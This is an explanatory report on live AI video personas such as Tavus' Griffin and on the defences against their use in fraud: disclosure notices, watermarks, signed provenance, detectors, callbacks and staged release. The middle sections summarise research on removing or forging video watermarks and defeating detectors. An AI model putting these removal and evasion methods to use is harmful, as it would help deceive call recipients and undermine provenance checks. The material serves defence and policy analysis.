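Disclosure is particularly difficult to preserve in clips. A random 30-second clip of the call would contain the whole reminder, which is repeated every five minutes, only about 4% of the time. Clips would therefore depend almost entirely on the label, which anyone can remove by cropping the video to the face.

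Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan have suggested making the disclosure harder to miss by passing AI voices through a ring modulator, the effect behind many old film robots, so that every word sounds artificial. People who join late and blind callers would hear it, and it would still be audible in most clips of the call. But callers have to know what the sound means, and under the EU guidelines a distinctive sound isn't enough by itself. It would also spoil the realism that customers pay for, which may be why no law requires it.

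Tavus could test any of these notices by repeating the calls from its study with the notice in place and asking people afterwards whether they had spoken to a human. If the notice works, almost nobody should say yes. Even if none of 54 callers did, the true rate could still be about 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 callers with no mistakes.

### Fraudsters won't disclose

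The main objection to disclosure laws is that they burden harmless callers, such as dental practices, without stopping criminals, who will ignore them.

One reply is that many criminals would rather rent a good system than build one. If the provider adds the notice to the sound and picture before they leave its servers, a fraudster who rents the system has to send the notice too, and the provider doesn't need to know which customers are dishonest. Tavus says it is building disclosure features for Griffin before a wider release. How much they reduce fraud will depend largely on whether customers can switch them off.

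A disclosure duty also makes enforcement easier. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show what the caller intended and often that the victim lost money. An authority that finds an undisclosed AI persona on a sales line can act on that alone, before anyone has paid.

The reply is weakest where the customer receives the video and passes it on. If callers join on the provider's own web page, the provider controls everything they see. But a fraudster can play a persona's output into Zoom as if from a webcam, crop out the label and start the sound after the announcement. Reminders and truthful answers would be harder to remove without leaving an awkward silence, so they may work better against fraudsters than the opening notice.

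A fraudster can also leave the notice in and explain it away. A fake finance director could say, "Sorry about that message, our new compliance software adds it to everybody's calls." Some employees would believe this, especially if real meetings already had labels for blurred backgrounds and automatic translation. A notice reading "There is no person on this call" is harder to explain away than a small icon.

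The duty can't be enforced on free software, because someone who runs AVTR-1 on their own graphics card can leave out any notice. A foreign provider could also attract customers by advertising that it gives no notice. The duty therefore works best while hosted systems are clearly better than anything a criminal can download. Griffin seems to have that lead now, but the downloadable parts are improving quickly.

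Widespread disclosure could even help fraudsters who don't disclose. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more inclined to believe false headlines without one. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 video calls from strangers use a persona, and that 45 of those disclose it. Only five of the 955 calls without a notice would be artificial, so people would be right to relax a little, but those five would come from people with something to hide.

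## Watermarks, signed video and other ways to check a call

When a fraudster cuts out the spoken notice and crops away the label, the person on the call needs another way to tell whether they are talking to an AI. Software can look for a hidden mark or a signed record that the provider added, or for faults in the picture. The person can also check the caller's story without relying on the video.

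### How software hides a mark and reads it back

A watermark is a short message, often a few dozen bits, hidden in a picture or sound by changes too small for people to notice. Many systems use two neural networks. An encoder takes a frame and the message and returns an almost identical frame, and a decoder estimates each bit of the message from a frame. Developers train the two together, blurring, cropping and compressing the marked frames so that the encoder learns to put the message where it will survive. Google's SynthID has this basic design. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that it marks a picture after another model has made it, so it can work with any image generator, and that the decoder doesn't need the unmarked original.

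Other schemes build the mark into the generator. *Video Signature* (2025) retrains the generator's last stage so that every frame comes out already marked. VideoShield encodes the message in the plus and minus signs of the random noise that a diffusion model turns into video. To read the message, the detector has to run the model backwards from the finished video. In tests by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (*VideoMarkBench*, 2025), adding this mark took less than 2 milliseconds per clip, but reading it took almost 11 seconds. The clips had at most 150 frames, or six seconds at 25 frames a second, so the detector would keep falling further behind a live call.

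Speech can carry a watermark too, but most schemes process more than a second of sound at a time, which is too long a delay for a conversation. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 40 milliseconds by hiding one bit in each piece of telephone-quality speech. Adding the bit takes about 12 milliseconds and reading it takes about 4. With the watermark at full strength, the decoder reads 98% of the bits correctly in clean speech. A 64-bit message would take about two and a half seconds to send.

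### What a live call adds

At 25 frames a second, a system has 40 milliseconds for each frame and needs most of that to draw the picture, though some generators are much faster. *Livatar-1* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a talking head that runs at 141 frames a second on one data-centre chip, or about 7 milliseconds a frame. Watermarking is also fairly quick. Video Seal, a widely tested scheme, took 158 milliseconds per clip in tests by Jiang and colleagues, or between 1 and 11 milliseconds a frame depending on the clip's length.

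Waiting for enough frames may be a bigger problem than computing time. A watermarking scheme that marks 16 frames together has to hold back the first until the last is ready, which adds about 0.6 seconds at 25 frames a second. That is longer than Griffin's 0.43-second delay from audio to video. But at least one existing scheme, REVMark, works in blocks of eight frames, as Griffin does.

Call software then compresses the video heavily, and more so when the connection is poor. Compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers won't miss, which is where many schemes hide their message. In *COVER*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well hidden messages survive compression, using 500 short generated videos and 12 settings of four standard video codecs. The table gives the share of hidden bits that each decoder read correctly. A decoder that can no longer detect the mark should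 get about 50% right by chance.

| Scheme | Light H.264 compression, % | Medium, % | Heavy, % | Average over all 12 settings, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVER | 99.7 | 98.0 | 85.3 | 93.7 |
| VideoShield | 99.8 | 96.8 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Video Seal | 94.2 | 62.1 | 50.5 | 67.1 |
| Video Signature | 59.3 | 49.7 | 44.1 | 50.6 |

COVER, the researchers' own scheme, had the lead, but it hides only eight bits. A verifier that required all eight to be correct would recognise just 71% of COVER's marked videos on average, against 97% for VideoShield. The clips were also tiny, at 256 by 256 pixels and 16 frames, and none went through real call software. Still, the results suggest that a mark can survive ordinary compression if its designers plan for it, and that a bad connection would erase the marks of several well-known schemes.

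A call also leaves no file to inspect later unless somebody records it, so the detector has to run during the call, on the recipient's device or inside the call software. It needs the right decoder for whichever company made the persona.

Finally, filming the screen with a phone can make a watermark unreadable. The filmed picture comes out tilted, unevenly lit and covered in moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera's pixels don't line up with the screen's. Researchers have worked on this for years, and *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) lists a series of schemes that simulate a camera during training. But in *TIACam*, Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong (2026) still call reading a mark accurately after real camera capture a major unsolved problem. A stronger mark would help, but Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *NiMark* that it usually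 makes the picture worse. A fraudster could film a screen to remove the mark on purpose, and a frightened relative who films a suspicious call on a second phone may destroy the mark they wanted to check.

### How many bits have to match?

A decoder returns an answer even when there is no mark to read. Suppose a provider hides the same 64 bits in every frame. That is a realistic length, since *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) uses it with one video model. In an unmarked frame, each bit that the decoder returns has a one in two chance of matching the provider's code. If the software counts a frame as marked when at least 48 bits match, the chance of a false match is

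P(48 or more) = [C(64,48) + C(64,49) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.000039

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. This is about 4 in 100,000, which sounds safe. But an hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, so the software would raise about 3.5 false alarms an hour on a perfectly ordinary call.

The solution is to pool the evidence from many frames.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms on unmarked video |
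|---|---|
| One frame matches | 3.5 an hour |
| Two frames match within the same second | One in about 620 hours |
| Three frames match within the same second | One in about 2 million hours |

Pooling frames also helps the software read marks that compression has damaged. If the decoder reads only 60% of the bits correctly, fewer than one marked frame in 100 will reach 48 matches. But if the software takes the majority value of each bit across 25 frames, or one second of video, it will get about 85% of the bits right, and about 98% of these one-second readings will reach 48. With ten seconds of video, almost every bit comes out right, so the software can require 60 matches out of 64. An unmarked video would reach that by chance in about four of every 100 trillion readings.

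These figures assume that frames are independent, which they aren't on a video call. If a striped curtain resembles the code in one frame, it probably will in the next, and compression may damage the same bits each time. A provider would have to measure the false alarm rate on many hours of real calls instead of relying on the formula.

A provider could give each customer a different code, instead of using one for the whole company, so that a recorded scam leads back to an account. Tracing fraudsters this way requires a stricter matching rule. If each of Tavus' roughly 150,000 existing customers had a random code, checking one unmarked frame under the 48-bit rule would produce about six false matches, and the provider might accuse six innocent businesses. Requiring 60 of the 64 bits to match would reduce the expected number to about six billionths. Customers, particularly journalists and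 activists, may still object to a hidden identifier in everything they make.

### Removing a mark, or adding one

Ordinary editing removes some watermarks by accident. Jiang and colleagues tested eight common edits on four watermarking schemes. Dropping, swapping or averaging frames did little damage, but strong compression made every detector miss some watermarks. None of the edits made a detector flag an unmarked video as watermarked.

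Deliberate attacks work much better. Attackers who knew the detector's inner workings defeated all three schemes tested that way, with changes small enough to leave the video looking fine. They could remove or forge a watermark. Forging took smaller changes, probably because developers train their systems to resist removal and largely overlook forgery. Attackers who could only submit videos and see the detector's results needed many attempts, but they could still remove watermarks. The way the detector combines results from individual frames also matters, because an attacker who drastically alters a few frames can shift an average a lot, while a majority vote stays correct until about half of the frames give the wrong result.

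An attacker can also have a generative model redraw the video without the watermark. *Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (2026) reports that after this was done, the decoders for three video watermarking schemes read only 49.8% to 50.3% of bits correctly, about the same as guessing. Most published attacks like these start from a finished clip. A fraudster on a live call would have to redraw each frame in about 40 milliseconds, which is harder, though fast face-swap software already does something similar.

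Watermarks can also be forged. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns of "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. A director caught on a genuine recording could add an AI company's watermark to a copy and cite it as proof that the recording is fake.

### Why no mark can be permanent

Theoretical work suggests that better engineering won't fully prevent watermark removal. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, even an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark. The attacker needs a way to make small random changes to a video and a way to tell whether it still looks good, so that they can discard changes that spoil the quality. Since a detector with few false alarms must treat most good videos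 as unmarked, enough of these changes will produce a good video that the detector treats as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even to know which watermarking scheme was used. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

However, "eventually" could be a long time. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that the proof gives no exact condition for when the mark disappears. This matters on a live call, where the attacker has little time to work on each frame.

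The other result puts a number on the trade-off. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) considers an attacker who adds random noise to a picture and has a model clean it up. An invisible mark moves the picture only a small distance, Δ, from the original. In the simplest version, with noise of standard deviation σ and a detector that raises false alarms at rate *a*, the share of marked pictures that the detector misses is at least

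Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) − Δ/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is as large as the mark (Δ/σ = 1) and the detector allows 1% false alarms, it must miss at least 91% of marked pictures. Cleaning up the picture afterwards can't help the detector, because it adds no information about the mark.

Video makes the mark easier to detect than a single frame does. If the same mark is in *n* frames and the attacker adds fresh noise to each one, the effective distance grows to Δ√*n*. Over 25 frames, the ratio of distance to noise rises from 1 to 5, and the minimum share of misses falls from 91% to 0.4%. There is no guarantee that anyone can build a detector that good. The attacker can also respond with five times as much noise, though that may start to degrade the picture.

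California's AI Transparency Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues argue that sophisticated attackers will be able to remove even the best ones. The sensible aim is to make removal take considerable effort. Gowal and colleagues describe a similar approach for SynthID, whose developers gave up on perfect security and concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult.

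### Signed records

A provenance record is stored alongside the video rather than in the picture itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if almost any part of the file changes. It adds the hash to a list of statements about the file, such as which device or AI model made it and how it was edited, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the list and whether the list or the file has changed since.

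A signed record is far more exact than a watermark, because the checker doesn't have to guess any bits, but it is much easier to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip the record. It describes the record as evidence when present, but says a missing record shows nothing either way.

A valid signature doesn't make the signed statement true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a signature certifies only which key signed the data and that the data hasn't changed since. Someone can also remove a file's record and sign a new one with different statements. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the C2PA standard lets some parts of a file go unchecked, and criticizes the standard's promoters for sometimes exaggerating what it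 can prove.

Live video has to be signed differently, because a file's hash can't be computed until the file is finished. The sender's software would have to sign the stream in pieces, perhaps once a second, and link each signature to the one before so that nobody could drop or reorder the pieces. A ten-minute call would need 600 signatures, which a laptop could easily produce. Re-compression is a bigger problem, because many call services adjust the video for each recipient, and the adjusted video no longer matches the sender's hash. The service could check the incoming signature and then sign its own version, but everyone on the call would have to trust the service. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a C2PA-based system for livestreaming platforms among its references, so researchers have at least begun work on signed live video.

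If call software supported signed streams, an honest provider could attach a statement that its AI made the video, and the software could show a warning that no customer could crop out. A laptop could also sign video from its own camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes doing this inside a camera's secure hardware, where other programs can't interfere. A persona fed into the call through a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a webcam, would then lack the camera's signature.

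A fraudster could still point a signing camera at a good monitor showing a fake person, and the signature would be genuine because the camera did record that picture. Until most laptops sign their video, an unsigned caller will usually be an ordinary person with an old computer. According to *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), C2PA also wouldn't help establish whether to trust video from a stranger who hasn't been through its verification process. Requiring everyone to go through it would reduce that gap but make anonymous calls harder for people with good reasons to make them.

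Watermarks and signed records work better together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using the watermark as a pointer to a fuller record stored elsewhere. The watermark carries too little information to describe a video's history, but it can survive the compression that destroys the signed record. Young and colleagues recommend the same combination. For a live persona, the stored record could be the provider's log of the session.

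### What a clean result from SynthID.com means

On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID.com, a standalone site for checking whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' AI (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Anyone with a suitable account can upload an image, video or audio file. For video and audio, the site shows which segments carry the watermark.

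*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's detection site recognises marks from only four companies, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's AI detection website is now available* (Bell, 2026) also mentions Apple, but the site's own list includes neither Apple nor Tavus. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded an image made with Grok, which comes from a company outside the scheme. The site found no mark, but warned that the image might have come from an organisation that wasn't a partner.

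Suppose that 10 of every 100 suspicious clips are AI-generated, that four of them come from participating companies, and that the site recognises nearly all clips from those companies. It will find no mark in about 96 clips, of which about six are fake. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 10% to about 6%. It is no help against a fraudster who deliberately chose a tool outside the scheme.

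A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. In Google's tests of a version for partners, the detector recognised 99.7% of marked images even after the worst edits tested, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. Those figures are for still images, and Rijo found no published accuracy rates for the public site. Heavy compression makes detection less accurate, so the site's advice is to upload the best copy available. A recording of a video call is usually a poor copy.

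Opening a detector to everyone also helps attackers, who can alter a video and upload it again until the mark disappears. Google limits daily use and bans automated checking. It also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, which might help spot repeated attempts. Young and colleagues recommend further precautions, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes a detector public.

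### Detectors and challenges during the call

Some detectors work without the provider's help by looking for faults that generators leave behind, such as a seam at the edge of a swapped face or skin that is too smooth. Because they learn from existing fakes, they tend to do worse on new kinds.

A challenge is meant to provoke such faults. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested challenges with six volunteers and two free face-swap programs. They recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a swapped face. In each, the person sat still for two seconds and then followed a random series of five to nine instructions, such as turning their head, smiling or covering an eye. A detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the frames.

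While people sat still, the detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine session 88% of the time. During the gestures, this rose to 99%. The complete system, which also required people to perform each gesture in time, let through two of the 72 fakes (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rejection rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 25%, and a bank that turned away even one honest customer in 20 would soon get complaints.

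Covering the face, which is often recommended, made detection worse against one of the programs, lowering the detector's score from 0.91 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Firc and colleagues had switched on the program's option to keep hands in front of the swapped face, but they didn't run the same test with it off. Turning the head gave the best average results, but the differences between most gestures were too small to be sure of.

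Response time is another clue. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete a gesture, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swap programs. On its own this is fairly weak evidence, because a slow connection or a stiff neck would also slow a genuine user down.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a live AI persona, which could fail in different ways. Face-swap software only has to keep the false face in place while the operator follows the instruction. Griffin doesn't overlay a face on an operator, so the model has to interpret "touch your left ear with your right hand" and then generate the movement. An unusual request might therefore work better than a common one, at least until developers train their models on it. A refusal is weak evidence of a fake, because a persona could claim to have a bad shoulder and some real people have one.

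*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes a detector that estimates where a caller is looking and compares this with what should be on their screen. The detector is designed to catch fraudsters who use someone else's face. An AI persona doesn't look at a screen, so its gaze might be easier to detect, but a developer who knew about the test could probably imitate a normal pattern.

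All of these checks have drawbacks. Six gestures at about three seconds each take roughly 20 seconds, which is reasonable for opening a bank account but too long at the start of every family call. Some disabled people can't perform the gestures. A detector has to analyse people's faces throughout the call, though running it on the recipient's own device would at least avoid sending every private conversation to another company.

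### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Imagine one that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, at a company where 1 call in 1,000 is fake. In 100,000 calls:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

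Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are right. Staff who find that nine of every ten alarms are false may well start to ignore them. With the error rates that Firc and colleagues measured, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right.

The detector is still useful if an alarm leads to another check instead of an accusation. It narrows 100,000 calls to about 1,100 that need checking, and only about 1 in 20,000 of the others is fake. Its alarms are also much more reliable on calls that are already suspicious. If 1 in 10 of those were fake, about 91% of the alarms would be right.

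### Checks that ignore the picture

After the Griffin launch, the consultant Neely (2026), in *Tavus and face-to-face AI*, recommended "deliberately old-fashioned channels" for important decisions, such as calling back on a known number, meeting in person, or confirming a payment through a second channel that the caller did not supply. This is one adviser's opinion, but the reasoning is sound, because a fraudster controls everything about the call they make, including the face, the voice and the link to join, but usually doesn't control the real finance director's telephone.

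The callback number must come from the company's own records, because a number given during a fraudulent call leads back to the fraudster. The number shown on an incoming call is little proof of who is calling. American telephone companies now sign calls to confirm which provider they came from, but Rabhi and colleagues note that this doesn't verify the caller's identity. They also note that a quarter to a third of calls with the two weaker levels of confirmation are robocalls. Staff also need permission to call back when the supposed chief executive has told them to keep the deal secret.

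Calling back costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. If it takes two people five minutes each and their time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $10. The average loss in the FBI's business email compromise complaints is about $123,000, so checking pays for itself if it stops one such fraud in every 12,300 payments. A company would probably check only large payments.

Families can agree on a phrase to ask for in an emergency. It costs nothing, but people forget it under stress, and anyone who says it to a fraudster has given it away. A persona could also ask for the phrase, so the person receiving the call should be the one who asks.

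CallShield automates the idea. Two people's phones store the same secret in advance. During the call, the recipient's phone sends a random challenge hidden in the sound, and the caller's phone combines it with the secret and sends back the result. Someone who overhears the exchange learns nothing they can use on a later call. The check succeeded in more than 99% of tests with clean speech and more than 95% with common distortions, and it never accepted a caller without the secret. But it took 63 seconds on average, and a frightened parent may agree to pay before then. It also confirms only that the caller has the right phone, so a bank's own AI persona would pass.

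A digital credential could help strangers, who share no secret. With one kind, an identity credential, the caller's phone proves that a government or bank has confirmed their name. This suits a bank customer, but most people wouldn't want to give their legal name to everyone they meet online.

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer checks once that somebody is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder's phone can then prove that it has a valid credential without showing whose it is, and two websites can't tell that the same person visited both.

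A personhood credential shows that a person has vouched for the call, but that person may not be the one on the screen. The holder could lend the credential to a persona or sell it. The compound division described earlier, with about 300 people, could supply about 300 credentials. That limit would still matter, because a fraudster who wanted to run a thousand calls at once would need a thousand credentials instead of a few graphics cards.

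Most objections to these credentials concern exclusion and control of personal data. People without documents or a modern phone may not be able to get a credential. An issuer that records faces or irises creates a target for thieves and governments. Websites may also require credentials they don't need.

### Which tools work against whom

A careless user means no harm but forgets to give the notice, or shares a clip without its label. A dishonest customer rents a hosted service to deceive people. Someone with an open model runs all the software on their own computer and can delete any part of it.

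| Check | Careless user | Dishonest customer | Someone running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark | Good, if someone runs the detector | Moderate; takes effort to remove and may identify the account | None if they leave it out |
| Signed record | Good until copying strips it | Weak | None if they leave it out |
| Picture detector or challenge | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, and weaker against new models |
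| Call-back or second channel | Good | Good | Good |
| Agreed phrase | Good between people who know each other | Good, until someone gives it away | Good, until someone gives it away |
| Personhood credential | Little needed | Limits the number of calls | Limits the number of calls |

Watermarks help most in the middle column. If a provider builds one into its service, every customer has to remove it or risk being traced, and many small-time fraudsters won't have the skill or patience to remove it. But this works only while attackers can't make equally good fakes without the provider. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) assumes this openly, since someone who can make equally good images has no need to remove a watermark. Once free systems like the one from Kravtsov and colleagues are as convincing as Griffin, watermarks will mainly identify people who made little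 effort to hide.

A call-back can expose a fraudster regardless of which software they use or how good it is, but only if the target has an independent number to try. Nobody has one for an invented person they met online.

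## Staged release and the argument for acting before the public has access

A call-back protects only people who think to make one, and most people have no reason to check a call that seems ordinary. The company behind a live persona can act earlier because it decides who may use the system and can withhold access until it has built safeguards.

### Between secrecy and open weights

Staged release means widening access in steps, each depending on what the step before has shown. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places it on a scale of six levels:

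- fully closed
- gradual or staged access
- hosted access, usually through the developer's own website
- access through a cloud service or an API, a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model
- downloadable access
- fully open

Solaiman writes that keeping a model more closed concentrates power in its developer, but opening it further makes the risks harder to manage.

The biggest change in releasing a live persona comes when people can download the model, because the developer can't enforce its rules, monitor use or revoke access on somebody else's machine. Until then, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and all three are possible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement.

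*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains the benefits of starting with a few selected deployers. The provider has more time to notice problems, can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and exposes fewer people to any fault it missed. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested opening a system up in stages, starting with research papers, then an API or test page, and finally the model's weights. A provider can stop partway, and may have good reason never to publish the weights of a system that can pass as human.

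*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, not developers, run the tiers. This would remove a conflict of interest, since a developer that decides when to widen access also earns money from doing so. But regulators would need people who can test such systems quickly, and most don't have many.

### What Tavus did with Griffin

Griffin-Lite is open only to a small group of trusted testers. Tavus' ordinary customers, who include Amazon, the Mayo Clinic and Salesforce, can't use it. DeepTech深科技 reports that Tavus limited access because the qualities that make the conversation natural also make it very easy to think there is a real person on the call. Tavus says it is building disclosure features and working with AI safety organisations, and that it will launch Griffin "soon" after solving these problems. It has given no date or price.

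On 1 December, Tavus still labelled Griffin a preview on its website. Since 22 November, it had added an entry called "Content Verification" to the site's research menu. Judging by its name, this may be a way to check whether Tavus made a video, which would fit the promised disclosure features.

Holding back access was sensible, but not entirely voluntary. Any provider that offers a live persona in Europe has had to build in disclosure since August, so Tavus had to do this anyway. What Tavus learns from the current testers may also not fully apply to the stronger model it plans to release widely.

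### How earlier decisions turned out

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers tested how credible people found GPT-2's text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of that text.

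But in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy of OpenAI's model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train. When OpenAI released its full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. We can't tell from this episode whether the caution had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. A year later it had not released the tool to the public. But anyone could buy voice cloning elsewhere, often from services that required users to do little more than tick a box. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam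 Altman, said that some financial institutions apparently still accepted it.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced VASA-1, which could animate a single photograph from an audio clip at up to 40 frames a second on one desktop graphics card. Microsoft published a research paper but said it would release no demo, API or product until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly. Nobody can be certain of that, so this amounted to an indefinite refusal. Other researchers released Hallo, a slower system, about two months after the announcement. In early 2025 a team at the Chinese company Ant Group released Ditto, which does a similar job to VASA-1 in real time.

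OpenAI used the delay in releasing GPT-2 to run tests and build a detector, so the delay had lasting value. Withholding Voice Engine and VASA-1 kept criminals from using those two systems but did little to stop them from getting similar tools elsewhere.

### What a hosted service can control

Checking customers' identities matters most, because penalties depend on it. Tavus forbids customers from opening several accounts to evade enforcement, but it can enforce this only if it recognises a banned customer who comes back. Asking only for an email address and a payment card won't stop a fraud ring. In the first stages of release, a provider could ask for a company registration, confirm the company's web domain and speak to a named employee.

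Interviewing every customer is easy when there are only 50. For 150,000, at half an hour each, it would take 75,000 hours, or about 42 people working for a year. The provider could automate most of the checks and interview only the customers who want to call the public. A well-prepared shell company would still pass, but the fraudsters would have to spend time and money preparing another each time they lost an account.

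A company can also limit whose face a customer may use. When Runway launched its characters in March 2026, it didn't permit characters depicting children, or public figures who had not authorised it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* says people who add their likeness to its video app decide who can use that likeness and can revoke access at any time.

These limits can loosen as a business grows. In 2024, Tavus' checks were meant to let customers make a digital double only of themselves, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Its current policy also allows copies of other people who consent. The safest choice for Griffin's first ordinary customers would be a fixed set of licensed faces, so that nobody could upload a photograph of their chief executive or an ex-partner.

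Logs can help a provider investigate a complaint only if they still exist when someone complains. Tavus may keep conversation logs that involve connected accounts, such as a user's Gmail, for up to 90 days, but a romance scam victim may take longer than that to realise what has happened. Keeping full recordings of everybody's calls for years would seriously intrude on their privacy, so a provider could keep the sound and video briefly and keep a short record of the account, time, face and any watermark code for much longer.

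Tavus uses automated moderation, has people review flagged content, and takes abuse reports by email. It can remove content, warn or suspend a customer, or inform the police, at its own discretion. Reporting is the weak point because the person deceived is usually not Tavus' customer and may not know which company generated the face. Showing the provider's name on screen would help that person report the abuse, and a public detector would help if a fraudster cropped the name out.

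### Halting a live stream

A company that makes ordinary video clips can check each one before anybody sees it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway does this. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful content, scan the customer's written prompt and any pictures, then scan the generated clip before the customer gets it. With streaming, the customer sees the video while the model is still making it, so the company can't check the finished clip first.

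On 16 September 2026, Runway announced a replacement for that missing check. Its software still scans the inputs, but faster. It then sends frames from the stream to a separate moderation model while the customer watches, and halts the stream if the model finds a problem. The moderation model is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each check, which keeps it quick.

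A check takes less than half a second on average. At 24 frames a second, the customer would typically see up to a dozen frames before the stream stopped, and more when a check ran slowly. In Runway's own tests, the input scan blocked most of the worst material. Borderline requests sometimes got through and briefly showed nudity before the software stopped the stream.

Runway runs a final check on the complete video before anyone can download or share it. A frame that looks harmless on its own can be objectionable in context. On a video call, this check could stop a recording from spreading, but the person on the call would already have seen and heard everything.

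Context matters even more for fraud, because every frame of a fake finance director asking for a transfer may show only a man at a desk. A live persona therefore needs checks on its words too. These are hard to get right. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, filters missed most romance scams.

The provider of a live persona has an advantage over a telephone company, because its software can inspect the words before the persona says them. Holding every reply for half a second to inspect it would raise Griffin-Lite's median response time from 1.89 seconds to about 2.4 seconds, which callers would notice. The provider could instead delay only replies that mention money, passwords or installing software.

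False alarms are another problem. Suppose the software checks two frames a second and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 100,000. A 20-minute call involves 2,400 checks, so the software would cut off about 2.4% of harmless calls of that length. It could wait for several suspicious frames before ending a call, but viewers would then see more of the content it is meant to block.

### When to move to the next stage

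A company should publish its conditions for release before it sees the results, because if it sets them afterward, it will be tempted to lower the standard. The thresholds below are suggestions for a system like Griffin, and reasonable people would choose different numbers.

| Step | Conditions to meet first |
|---|---|
| From selected testers to vetted businesses whose users all know they will meet an AI | With the notice on, none of 300 callers takes the persona for a human. When testers ask in 1,000 different ways whether it is an AI, it answers truthfully at least 990 times. |
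| From vetted businesses to ordinary customers who call the public | Outside testers try to copy 300 volunteers who have refused consent, and fail every time. In drills, the provider suspends an account within an hour of a credible fraud report at least 95% of the time. |
| From a hosted service to downloadable weights | Free systems of similar quality already exist, and an independent test finds that this release would add little harm. |

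Three hundred attempts without a failure still leave room for a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million attempts.

Counting misuse is less informative in the early stages. If 5,000 calls by selected testers produced no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 600 frauds in a million calls. The rate could be far higher after public release, because the selected testers are unlikely to include criminals. The provider should pay people to attack the system instead of relying on a trial in which no fraud occurred.

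Somebody other than the provider should run at least the tests on callers, as is being arranged in voice AI. AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* announces a partnership between the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and a leading voice company, partly to measure how well people can tell AI from humans in real-time voice conversations. A similar arrangement for video, with a promise to publish the results whatever they were, would be much more convincing than the seller's own test on 54 people.

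The provider would also have to repeat the tests after any major change, such as a stronger model or a new language, and narrow access again if the system failed them.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for doing this work before the public has access runs as follows:

1. Many people will take the system for a person.
2. That mistake enables serious harm.
3. The developer can reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
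4. The work does more good before release than after it.
5. Waiting changes the outcome even though others have similar tools.

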